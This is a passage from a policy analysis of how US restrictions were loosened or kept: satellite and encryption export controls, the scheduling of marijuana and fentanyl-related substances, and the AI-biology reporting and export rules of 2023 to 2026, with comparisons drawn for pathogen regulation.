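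Gates's larger plan remained unfinished. The administration never made a detailed proposal for a single licensing agency, and the two lists were still separate in 2020. Merging the agencies and the lists would have needed legislation, which Congress did not pass. Officials also postponed a plan to sort items into three tiers of sensitivity. A centre to coordinate enforcement opened in 2012, but in March 2019 government auditors found that it still lacked agreed procedures for working with the intelligence agencies. The Commerce, State and Defense departments did begin to use a common computer system.

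Critics feared that looser controls would spread weapons. If a company can ship a part without a licence, officials lose the chance to vet the buyer first, and the buyer may pass the part on. Under the Initiative's safeguards, a foreign company that receives goods through the exception for friendly countries must agree in writing to the exception's conditions, and needs a licence to send a former munitions item elsewhere. But these safeguards depend on enforcement, and the Commerce bureau reported that the reform had added to its licensing and enforcement burden. The concern is most serious for firearms, which are easy to resell and need no special expertise to use. It is less serious for satellite components, which are of little use to a buyer without a space programme.

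### What finally moved Congress

By January 2002, less than three years after the controls took effect, a House bill proposed returning satellites to Commerce Department control, except for exports to China, according to Kan. The change did not become law, even with the exception for China. The Space Review reported in May 2012 that earlier failures had left some people in the industry sceptical that reform would succeed that year.

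By then Congress had an assessment it had ordered from the departments responsible for military secrets. A member who voted for reform could cite the Pentagon instead of the satellite companies, which mattered because the original scandal had been about a company's political donations. The companies were still important because they had a trade association to press their case, and the spread of ITAR-free satellites gave them evidence that the controls were pushing customers towards foreign suppliers. Gates's support for the wider reform probably also helped.

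The carve-out made the bill easier to support, since China, the country that had caused the alarm, would gain nothing. It also meant that the ban on China did not depend on the item-by-item review. The departments had recommended denying these exports, citing China's record on missile proliferation and its efforts to acquire American technology, but Congress put the ban into a statute that again has no review date. If a component became harmless, officials could not remove it from the ban just by updating a list.

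The departments also proposed regular reviews that could move space items in either direction between the two lists. An item could move to a lower level of control on the Commerce list only if State, Defense and Commerce all agreed, but the plan did not require this for tighter controls.

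## Encryption: export limits undone by courts, industry and foreign supply

The US government also treated encryption software as a weapon, and through most of the 1990s it limited the strength of what American companies could sell abroad. Unlike the satellite controls, these limits were mostly in regulations that the executive branch could rewrite by itself, and it dropped most of them in January 2000. Officials still saw a risk. When they announced the change, Attorney General Janet Reno said more terrorists and criminals would use encryption as a result.

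### Why the government controlled encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. American intelligence agencies rely on reading foreign communications, which strong encryption can prevent. Until 1983 every encryption product was on the State Department's Munitions List, and each export needed its own licence.

In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council committee of 16 experts, 13 of them with security clearances, concluded that the export controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials accepted they could not prevent forever. The other was to let the government see what companies were building, because companies had to submit products for review before exporting them. A restriction meant only to delay should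 loosen with time, but no one was required to review the Munitions List periodically, whereas the Commerce Department had to review its own list.

In 1992 the government agreed with a software trade association to ease exports of mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. The committee found no analytical basis for that number and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could get stronger products for their transactions.

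Officials then offered to allow exports with longer keys in return for access to the keys. Under key escrow, later called key recovery, users of strong encryption leave a copy of the key with a third party, and police can obtain it with legal authority. In 1995 the Clinton administration proposed easing exports of 64-bit software with escrowed keys. Vice President Al Gore said in July 1996 that looser limits depended on industry accepting escrow, according to American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption*. From January 1997, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery.

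### The arithmetic of key length

A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* digits, each a one or a zero, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys. An attacker who finds no flaw in the encryption method can still try every key, and each added bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer than a 40-bit key, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many keys to try.

In January 1996, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long the computer would have needed to try every key at that speed.

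| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | about 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | about 700,000 years |

The National Research Council committee recommended easy export for products using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit method that the government had published in 1975. It judged DES "good enough" for most purposes for another decade, because only very well-funded organisations could search so many keys. It also noted that computer speeds doubled about every 18 months. At that rate, faster hardware offsets one bit of key length every 18 months, so a 56-bit key would take 24 years to become as weak as a 40-bit key was in 1996.

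In July 1998, two years after the report, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, more than 100,000 times as many as the student's computer, for about three times the price. The comparison is rough, since the two machines attacked different ciphers. But no one could have predicted this result by extrapolating from ordinary computers, because the group had built chips that only tested keys.

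The committee had said that officials should raise the key-length limit periodically as technology improved. This would have helped, but it would not have settled the underlying conflict. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, would let a product be exported only if the agency could break its encryption. If so, the committee pointed out, officials and customers could never agree on a key length. A limit on the computing power used to train biological AI models could also become outdated if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

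### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle partly to show that the export rules were absurd. The government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce data to a short code that is hard to turn back into the original. Snuffle could turn a hash function into an encryption system. When Bernstein asked to publish it, the State Department told him he needed a licence for the program, for instructions in English, and for his academic paper. He sued in February 1995, and the department then dropped its claim over the paper.

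Federal judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In December she held that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it required official permission before publication. Just before that ruling, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration issued *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) on December 30.

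Moving encryption to the Commerce Department loosened the rules less than it might seem, because Commerce denied encryption the exemptions it normally gave to software that was publicly available or already on sale abroad. An author could export a printed book of encryption code freely but needed a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk.

Judge Patel struck down the Commerce Department's version of the rules in 1997, and an appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one on May 6, 1999. Judge Fletcher (1999), who wrote the majority opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, objected mainly to how the licensing worked. Officials had unlimited discretion, they faced no deadline once they had referred an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal. The dissenting judge argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to run it rather than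 read the ideas in it. A federal court in Ohio had taken the same view in 1998.

Fletcher's opinion did not last as a precedent, because the appeals court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel. She dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. A legal commentary, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), accused the government of softening its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down, and of promising not to prosecute people the rules still covered.

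### The relaxation of 1998 to 2000

The limits came down in several steps, most of which removed conditions for particular buyers.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| September 1998 | White House announces stronger exports for finance, health care and online commerce |
| September 1999 | White House announces a new approach for all sectors |
| January 2000 | Any key length to non-government customers in most countries |
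| October 2000 | No waiting period, and equal treatment for government customers, in the European Union and eight other countries |

Before the 1999 announcement, companies generally needed a licence to export products with keys longer than 56 bits, according to Computerworld's *US relaxes encryption controls*. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), effective January 14, largely replaced that limit with a technical review. A company submitted its product once and could start selling it to non-government customers 30 days later unless the bureau objected. It could lengthen the key in a product that had already passed review by sending a letter certifying that nothing else had changed. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, except for ordinary retail products. The rule did not change the restrictions on seven countries that the United States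 accused of supporting terrorism.

Anyone could now publish open-source encryption code online without a review, after sending the bureau a copy or the internet address. The Bernstein case explains this change more plausibly than it explains the rest of the relaxation, since the change removed the need for permission to publish. But the bureau attributed the change partly to the growth of open-source software. Fletcher had also stressed that her ruling did not treat all software as speech, and her reasoning did not require the government to lift export limits on commercial products.

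Pressure from business explains that part of the change better. About half of American information technology companies' sales went to foreign customers, and maintaining separate versions of a product was expensive, so many companies sold the weaker version everywhere. Netscape sold a boxed web browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States but limited the downloadable version to exportable strength, and most Americans used the download because it was more convenient. The export rules therefore made Americans' communications less secure, even though no law restricted encryption inside the country.

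The controls also hurt American companies abroad. The National Research Council committee heard that intruders had broken into a multinational company's customer-support office in China and apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have reduced the damage, but the export rules had hindered its use at the Chinese-owned site. Licensing decisions could take months or years, while companies often had to close sales within weeks.

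Foreign supply was a weaker argument against export controls in 1996 than industry claimed. One company's survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by that March, but that included American ones. The committee studied brochures and manuals for foreign products and found that many of the products had serious flaws, including a British one that accepted a single character as a key. The Commerce Department and the NSA had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The committee concluded that the controls were still slowing the spread of encryption, because American companies dominated the market and few foreign ones had filled the gap.

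But the committee expected this advantage to disappear, and strict controls could speed its loss by giving foreign companies a reason to compete. The controls were also easy to evade, because an American company could legally sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would then add the encryption itself. Major powers already used their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect.

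Congress added pressure with bills that would have removed most of the controls. Officials presented their plan as a more balanced alternative in the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999). The announcement came exactly a year after Gore promised to review the policy within a year, so the government had committed to the review before the appeals court ruled in Bernstein's favour. The officials' public reasons do not show how much each pressure mattered.

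### What the security agencies kept

*Rendering Unto CESA?* reports that Representative Curt Weldon, who had supported strict controls, asked officials whether they had changed their minds after years of warnings. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre had already denied at the White House briefing that the new policy was a relaxation. He said the old rules had become so complicated that people made mistakes, and that his department had written the first draft of the new rules. The military had reason to want good encryption because it used computer networks more than any other organisation in the country.

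Hamre's denial is hard to reconcile with what exporters could now do. But the agencies could still see what companies were selling, which was the controls' second purpose. Hamre opposed the bills in Congress because they would have ended the technical review before export and the reports afterwards. The agencies gave up much of their power to delay the spread of encryption and planned to spend more on tools for dealing with it.

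Reno also wanted help for the police. The administration's Cyberspace Electronic Security Act would have funded an FBI technical centre, protected the secrecy of police methods, and set rules for access to keys stored with a third party. It would not have required anyone to store a key. Congress did not pass it.

The dispute later moved from exports to locked devices. In February 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to help it open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, arguing that software that defeated the phone's protections would endanger its other customers. The government withdrew its demand in March after someone else opened the phone. The FBI had a serious interest in the evidence, and the case fits Reno's prediction that easier access to encryption would make some investigations harder. It also showed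 that investigators could sometimes open a phone without having a way to unlock every device.

Encryption exporters still had duties long after 2000. In 2010 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* replaced the 30-day review for less sensitive products with registration and a yearly report in which companies classified their own products. The bureau later dropped the registration. In 2021 it ended the notice requirement for most public source code, but kept it for code using non-standard encryption methods. More sensitive products still needed a government classification, some required sales reports twice a year, and certain sales to foreign governments needed a licence. These duties are much lighter than the old limits, and they still give the government some of the information it had about the market.

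### How far the lesson carries over to biology

The National Research Council committee noted that officials could control encryption hardware much like ordinary weapons, but that anyone could copy software perfectly at almost no cost, and people could carry an algorithm across a border in their heads. Similarly, a vial of virus is a physical object, whereas a genome sequence or a trained AI model is a file. Once a file is public, an export rule can do little to stop a determined person from getting it.

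Encryption and pathogens cause harm in different ways, though. Officials could not recall encryption software after its release, but they could respond to its spread with new investigative tools, and the damage came through many separate cases. Nobody can patch a pathogen that is already spreading between people. Encryption also directly protects the people who use it, so even the Defense Department benefited from its spread. A published method for making a virus more dangerous might help vaccine researchers, but it does not protect everyone who downloads it.

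This makes leakage a weaker reason to lift a control in biology. The encryption controls mostly stopped people who relied on commercial products, while the best-resourced intelligence targets could make their own. A biological control that stops only people with little skill or money could still be worth keeping, because one successful attack might do enormous harm. Before lifting such a control because the material is available elsewhere, officials would need to know whether those people could obtain the material and use it.

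## Schedule I drugs: a restriction that hinders the research needed to lift it

American drug law requires evidence before its strictest controls can be relaxed, but those controls make the evidence harder to collect. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs with a risk of abuse into five lists called schedules, and Schedule I is the strictest. People may make, supply or possess Schedule I drugs only for federally approved research. Heroin and LSD are in Schedule I, and nearly all marijuana was too until April 2026.

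### What puts a drug in Schedule I

A drug belongs in Schedule I if it has a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted safety for use under medical supervision. A drug's schedule therefore depends on its medical use as well as its danger. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, can kill at a dose of two milligrams, but it is in Schedule II because doctors use it to treat severe pain.

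The Attorney General normally leaves scheduling to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a law enforcement agency in the Justice Department. In the ordinary process, DEA must first get a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department, HHS. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the eight factors that HHS considers:

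- the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse;
- its pharmacological effects;
- the state of scientific knowledge about it;
- its history and current pattern of abuse;
- the scope, duration and significance of that abuse;
- the risk to public health;
- the risk of psychological or physical dependence;
- whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control.

If HHS recommends against controlling a drug, DEA may not schedule it. According to Marks (2025), Congress divided the work this way so that health officials would make the medical decisions and the Attorney General would make the law enforcement decisions. In practice, DEA follows HHS closely. A September 2026 GAO report found that DEA's final decisions matched HHS's recommendations in all 84 cases where a comparison was possible, according to Mondaq's *"Marijuana" Rescheduling Delayed, Again. What It Could Mean,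 And What Comes Next* (2026).

The ordinary process is one of four ways to schedule a drug, and the government has used the other three for the changes that matter most here.

| Route | Who decides | What the decision requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rulemaking | DEA, with HHS's evaluation | All eight factors and a chance for a formal hearing | Marijuana proposal of May 2024 |
| Emergency order | DEA | Three of the eight factors; lasts two years, or three at most | Fentanyl-related substances, 2018 |
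| Treaty order | Attorney General or DEA | None of the usual findings, if a drug treaty requires control | Medical marijuana, 2026 |
| Statute | Congress | A majority vote and the president's signature, or an override | Marijuana, 1970; fentanyl-related substances, 2025 |

The DEA can use the emergency route to put a drug into Schedule I, but it has no similarly fast way to take one out.

### Why the requirement is circular

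To move a drug out of Schedule I through the ordinary process, DEA needs evidence that the drug has a medical use or no potential for abuse. For decades DEA judged medical use by a five-part test, which required adequate safety studies and well-controlled trials showing that the drug worked. A scientist planning such a trial needs approval from a university and a state before registering with DEA. The scientist must then store the drug securely, keep detailed records, admit inspectors, and ask DEA again before adding another drug or changing the amount. DEA also limits how much of each Schedule I drug manufacturers may produce for research each year.

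None of this forbids a trial, and GAO found that DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances after 2018. Researchers still complained about how long approval took. GAO examined these complaints by interviewing 21 organisations, searching articles published since 2010 and reviewing two years of DEA's application data. From these sources it could learn what slows researchers down, but not how many chose another subject. Like the satellite licensing figures, the 100% approval rate leaves out everyone who never applied. It also suggests that the screening rarely stops an unsuitable applicant, although 28 is a small number.

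Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, made the circularity explicit in December 2025, when President Trump signed an order directing the Attorney General to move marijuana to Schedule III. Kennedy said at the signing that the evidence was anecdotal "because we have not been able to do scientific studies". *Kennedy's Own Words Raise Questions About DOJ's Marijuana Rescheduling Order* (2026), a press release from MMJ International Holdings, quotes the remark, citing an official transcript. The company develops medicines from cannabis and objects to how the government loosened the rules. It treats the remark as an admission that the case for loosening was unproven, but Kennedy offered the lack of studies as a reason to loosen the rules.

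### How marijuana left Schedule I in part

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I when it passed the 1970 Act, and it did not have to make the findings that the Act requires of DEA. By August 1972 the Justice Department was already considering a petition to decontrol marijuana. In 1977, in a case brought by the campaign group NORML, a federal appeals court held that DEA must sometimes consult the health department even when it schedules a drug to comply with a treaty.

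Marijuana's federal schedule stayed the same while state laws changed. California allowed medical use in 1996, and 40 states now do. Twenty-four states have also removed some criminal penalties for recreational use by adults. Since the 2015 budget, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) notes that the ban only limits enforcement. A licensed dispensary was still committing a federal crime, and its protection depended on Congress renewing the ban in each budget.

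In August 2023 HHS recommended moving marijuana to Schedule III, alongside ketamine and anabolic steroids. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) summarises the evidence. HHS compared harms from marijuana and other abused drugs, including poisonings, emergency visits, hospital admissions and overdose deaths, in some cases adjusting for how many people used each drug. Marijuana ranked at or near the bottom on many of these measures, while heroin, cocaine and oxycodone were usually near the top. The figures included people using very potent products. HHS also found that withdrawal from marijuana was about as severe as withdrawal from tobacco.

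HHS acknowledged that different groups of people use each drug and that the rankings varied between databases. It also did not find marijuana harmless, since 30% of people who used it nonmedically did so on at least 20 days a month. But the comparison is good evidence that marijuana causes fewer serious outcomes than heroin, which was in the same schedule, and than cocaine and oxycodone, which were in the less strict Schedule II. This evidence for relaxing the restriction came mainly from observing millions of people who used marijuana, often in breach of federal law, which had failed to prevent that use.

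That left the question of accepted medical use, for which HHS replaced the five-part test with a two-part one. Under the new test, licensed practitioners must have wide experience with the drug under state programmes, and some credible science must support at least one of its uses. Justice Department lawyers concluded in April 2024 that the old test was too narrow because it ignored medical use that states had authorised. *DEA Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing Closes With Government Not Meeting Its Burden* (MMJ International Holdings, 2026) reports that a senior Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official testified that marijuana "would not have passed" the old test. If this account, which comes from one party, is accurate, the government changed the test instead of waiting for the trials that the old one required.

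The change is defensible, because requiring a completed programme of clinical trials is a poor way to judge a drug whose legal status discourages them. But much of the medical experience that now counts as evidence exists because of decisions by state voters and legislators, so a drug could in principle qualify because it was popular, with only modest scientific support.

### The April 2026 order

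The Justice Department proposed moving all marijuana to Schedule III in May 2024, but the proposal stalled. In April 2026 Trump complained that officials were "slow-walking" it, according to FDA Law Blog (2026). Days later the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, rescheduled some marijuana under a treaty provision of the Act, which let him skip the hearing. The provision allows the Attorney General to place a drug covered by a treaty in whichever schedule he considers most appropriate for meeting U.S. treaty obligations, "without regard to" the usual findings and procedures. Blanche still cited HHS's evaluation and said his choice followed it closely.

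The order took effect on April 28, 2026. It covers both marijuana sold under state medical licences and FDA-approved medicines that contain plant-derived THC, the main intoxicating compound in marijuana.

| Who is affected | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| State-licensed medical dispensaries | Illegal under federal drug law; no ordinary business tax deductions | Can register with DEA and comply with federal drug law; deductions allowed |
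| Patients with a state medical certificate | Possession illegal under federal law | Possession apparently lawful |
| Researchers | Special registration; marijuana from DEA-registered sources | Special registration remains; marijuana from state licensees allowed |
| Recreational sellers and users | Illegal under federal law | No change |

Researchers gain less from the order than the public arguments for it implied. A 2022 law, the Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act, set up separate procedures for approving marijuana research that still apply whatever schedule the drug is in. The Congressional Research Service concludes that this might limit the effect of rescheduling on research. The order may help scientists most by letting them study the products patients buy.

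The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty, also limits how far the government can loosen restrictions. It obliges countries to license growers and manufacturers, limit production, and require permits for imports and exports. Schedule III meets most of these obligations but does not normally require import and export permits, so the order had to add them for marijuana.

The wider proposal is still undecided. DEA's chief administrative law judge held hearings in June and July 2026 on rescheduling the remaining marijuana, including recreational marijuana. On September 29 he paused the case because opponents wanted to add GAO's new report on scheduling, which found that both DEA and the FDA lacked comprehensive written procedures. National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026) notes that GAO neither recommended against rescheduling marijuana nor found the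 FDA's evaluation flawed. The gaps in procedure presumably also affected decisions to impose controls, but in this case they delayed a decision on whether to relax them.

In October the judge refused to hear more testimony but allowed further briefs (Angell, 2026, *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*). The parties had filed the last of them by November 6, but the judge had not yet issued his recommendation (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). DEA's administrator must review the recommendation before the agency can issue a final rule, which opponents could challenge in court.

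Opponents have sued over the April order, and The Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026) reports that the parties proposed February 19, 2027, as the deadline for final briefs. Meanwhile, DEA is carrying out the order. By mid-November, it had registered more than 900 medical dispensaries, according to FDA Law Blog.

The government partially relaxed the restriction two years and eight months after HHS recommended a broader relaxation. It probably chose the schedule based on HHS's evidence, but it seems to have acted when it did because of a presidential order.

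### Fentanyl-related substances: temporary control becomes permanent

Officials could study decades of marijuana users, but they knew almost nothing about many of the fentanyl analogues the government placed in Schedule I on February 6, 2018. Traffickers had been selling these variants of the fentanyl molecule, and when DEA controlled one, they could switch to another. Prosecutors could still charge people over an unlisted analogue, but they had to prove in each case that its structure and effects qualified.

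DEA responded with an emergency order that covered a whole class of chemicals. A chemical counted as a "fentanyl-related substance" if it differed from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change to the molecule and was not already in a schedule. The class contains thousands of possible chemicals, some of which may not exist yet. This makes the order a precautionary rule in the strict sense, although the danger was real. One known analogue, carfentanil, is an estimated 10,000 times as potent as morphine.

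The order was due to end after two years, but Congress extended it to May 2021 and then several more times, finally to September 30, 2025. On July 16, 2025, Trump signed the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act, which put the class in Schedule I permanently. By then, the emergency measure had lasted almost seven and a half years. Temporary laws in other fields have also become permanent.

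During that time HHS never evaluated the class well enough for DEA to make the order permanent itself. DEA had asked for an eight-factor analysis, but HHS had not completed one by March 2021. Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the effects, medical value and potential for abuse of many of the chemicals were unknown, which appears to have kept DEA from using the ordinary process. Congress did not need such an analysis, so the lack of evidence did not prevent it from making the restriction permanent.

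Federal health and drug-policy officials told GAO that some chemicals in the class might turn out to have a medical use, or little or no potential for abuse. Two close relatives of fentanyl, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, have no abuse potential, though the class definition already excluded them. They show that chemicals with similar structures can have different effects, which is some reason to expect that the class also contains inactive chemicals.

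Nearly everyone involved foresaw this problem. According to a committee hearing transcript (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021), a group of federal agencies recommended in 2019 that Congress create a quicker way to remove such chemicals, and the Biden administration's 2021 proposal for permanent control included one. Several rival bills also included one, but the HALT Fentanyl Act does not. If a laboratory finds that a covered chemical is inactive, DEA can still remove it, but only through the ordinary process.

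Until then, anyone who handles the chemical illegally may face the mandatory minimum sentences that apply to other fentanyl analogues. More than 100 civil rights groups had objected to class-wide control, partly because it extended these penalties. One of the rival bills, the SAFE Act, would have exempted the class from mandatory minimums and allowed courts to resentence people if DEA later removed the chemical from Schedule I.

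Supporters had some evidence that the 2018 order worked. Law enforcement came across fewer analogues that DEA had not individually scheduled, although GAO did not determine why. China, a main source of the drugs, introduced its own class-wide control in May 2019, so the American order's effect is hard to isolate. Deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising, but fentanyl itself could account for the increase.

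Prosecutors seldom used the new category at first. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* lists two federal cases involving fentanyl-related substances in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, compared with 895 and 1,023 involving fentanyl. Either the order deterred traffickers or it added little to existing law. Seven years of temporary control could have helped determine which, but Congress made the order permanent without requiring an answer.

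### Easier research under the same Act

The Act that made class-wide control permanent also made research on all Schedule I drugs easier. Scientists qualify for its quickest procedure if the FDA has cleared their drug for human trials, or if HHS, the Defense Department or the Department of Veterans Affairs conducts or funds the work. Qualifying scientists who already hold a DEA registration for research on Schedule I or II drugs can start 30 days after notifying DEA. If they don't hold one, DEA has 45 days from a complete notice to register them or begin formal steps to refuse.

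Other provisions remove smaller obstacles. Colleagues at the same institution can work under one scientist's registration, and a single registration can cover several sites in the same city or county. A registered laboratory doesn't need a new inspection to add a drug from the same schedule or a less strict one. It can also make small quantities of a drug for its own research, though it may not grow marijuana.

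A scientist who is studying a drug when the DEA adds it to Schedule I can now continue, provided they already have a Schedule I registration and apply within 90 days to cover that drug.

These changes should make the evidence easier to collect, but they help less with privately funded basic research, which often does not qualify for the quickest procedure. They also do not require anyone to act on the findings. A scientist could show within a year that a fentanyl-related substance is inactive and still have to wait for DEA to begin a rulemaking.

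### When a company wants the drug out

Some cannabis medicines left Schedule I long before April 2026, including Marinol and Syndros, which contain synthetic THC. Cannabidiol, another compound in cannabis, does not intoxicate. In September 2018 DEA put FDA-approved cannabidiol medicines containing no more than 0.1% THC in Schedule V, the least strict schedule. This allowed doctors to prescribe Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine.

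These cases show that trials are possible under Schedule I. A company that expects to sell a medicine can pay for the studies and put up with the delays, and FDA approval then establishes that the drug has a medical use. Nobody has the same reason to pay for trials of the marijuana plant, since a company that proved the plant's value would have to share the market with every other grower.

A company also has reason to seek looser rules only for its own product. The 2018 decision loosened the rules on approved cannabidiol medicines but left the plant in Schedule I. A company that has paid to meet the strict rules may even lose from a general relaxation. MMJ has a DEA-registered laboratory and FDA permission to test its medicines, and the April order lets dispensaries supply marijuana without completing comparable trials. MMJ's complaints about weak evidence may be correct, but it has a commercial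 reason to make them.

The April order appears to place future FDA-approved medicines containing plant-derived THC directly in Schedule III, so a company that proves its product works would not also have to persuade DEA to reschedule it.

### The case for strict scheduling, and the comparison with pathogens

Supporters of strict scheduling can point out that waiting to control a new opioid often means waiting for people to die. In the time it takes to study one chemical, traffickers can sell it and develop the next. The attorneys general of all the states told Congress that the scheduling system lagged behind the manufacturers. Supporters can also argue that Schedule I delays useful medicines without banning them, since it permits research. These are strong reasons to control a class of chemicals quickly, but they don't justify a slow process for removing an inactive chemical from Schedule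 I.

The argument for keeping marijuana in Schedule I is that a drug should be proven as a medicine before the government treats it as one. Opponents of rescheduling also argued at the 2026 hearing that it would weaken transport-safety laws and make it harder for employers to manage their operations. These are reasonable policy concerns, but they have little to do with whether marijuana meets the definition of Schedule I.

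Pathogen rules have a milder form of the same circularity, because scientists must work under the select agent list's restrictions even when their studies might justify removing a pathogen, such as the typhus bacterium, from the list. But CDC can remove a pathogen without proof that it is useful, whereas moving a drug out of Schedule I usually depends on showing a medical benefit. Officials removed *Brucella*, for example, because they judged it unlikely to pose a severe threat.

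The kind of evidence that helped the case for loosening marijuana rules is not available for dangerous pathogens. Drug use harms people in many separate cases, so health officials can count overdoses and compare drugs, and states could try looser marijuana rules while the federal ban remained. A state that tried looser rules for a pandemic virus could not contain the result of a mistake, and years without an accident would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Companies would also earn little from getting a pathogen off a list, except perhaps a vaccine maker whose work the listing obstructs.

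The fentanyl case is a closer parallel because it concerns how to write a rule for things nobody has tested. A rule that covers a whole class of organisms or genetic sequences by their features would include some harmless members, as the five chemical changes do. Chemists can test a fentanyl analogue for opioid activity in the laboratory, but biologists have no equally simple test for whether an altered virus would spread between people. A quick way to exempt harmless members would therefore be harder to design for pathogens than for fentanyl analogues, for which Congress did not include one.

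## AI-biology rules from 2023 to 2026

The United States issued its first rules specifically for AI in biology in 2023. Since then the government has required reports on large biological models, controlled exports of AI models and of the laboratory machines that supply them with data, and twice set conditions for buying synthetic DNA. AI companies have also added safeguards. Some of the government's rules ended within months, far sooner than the controls on satellites or marijuana, but none ended because officials found that the risk was lower.

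### The reporting threshold for biological models

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report on their most powerful AI models. A company had to describe its training plans, its safety test results, and how it protected the model's weights, the learned numbers a model needs to run. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes and proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Biological models were much smaller than the largest chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them.

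A common approximation puts the computing used in training at six operations for each parameter (weight) and each unit of data. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Evo 2 was trained with about 22 times the computing power set as the biological threshold, but its developers had left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants as a precaution. The threshold was a reasonable way to decide who should report, but a poor measure of danger, because on computing power alone Evo 2 would look more worrying than a small model trained only on dangerous viruses.

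President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report before Evo 2 appeared. The White House called the order's requirements burdensome and bad for innovation, and did not claim that biological models had proved safe.

Better evidence came two months later, in March 2025, when the National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a study of AI and biosecurity that Biden's order had also commissioned. The study found that existing tools could help design toxins and other fairly simple molecules, but could not design a new virus from scratch. An official could have used this to argue for a higher threshold. By September, however, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford had used Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. These were based on a known virus and posed no danger to people, but an official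 who had relaxed the rule in March would then have had good reason to review it.

A reporting requirement is much less of a burden than a ban, and it gives officials information they could use to relax or tighten other rules. Revoking the requirement reduced the burden on companies only slightly and left the government with less information.

### The January 2025 export rules

In its last days, the Biden administration issued two export rules on AI and biology. The broader one, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, controlled advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most powerful AI models. The Commerce Department argued that such models could help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction, among other dangers.

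The rule exempted models whose weights were already public and closed models less powerful than the best public one. The control would therefore have loosened as public models improved, without anyone having to petition for it. The reasoning resembled the foreign-supply argument in the encryption dispute, and it has the same weakness when applied to biology.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, so nobody learned how the automatic loosening would work. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Neither objection provides new information about biological risk.

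The second rule covered certain flow cytometers, which measure and sort cells, and certain mass spectrometers, which identify proteins. Commerce reasoned that these machines produce the detailed data needed to train biological AI models, which a rival country could use for military purposes. This rule stayed in force when the first one ended, and in October 2026 the Treasury Department proposed restricting American investment in the same kinds of equipment. According to the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*, the proposal would prohibit certain transactions with foreign firms that develop or produce particular cell sorters, mass spectrometers, bioinformatics tools or automated laboratories. Congress had named five sectors for the new investment rules, and the Treasury Secretary used a power in the law to add biotechnology.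 Comments on the proposal were due by December 7.

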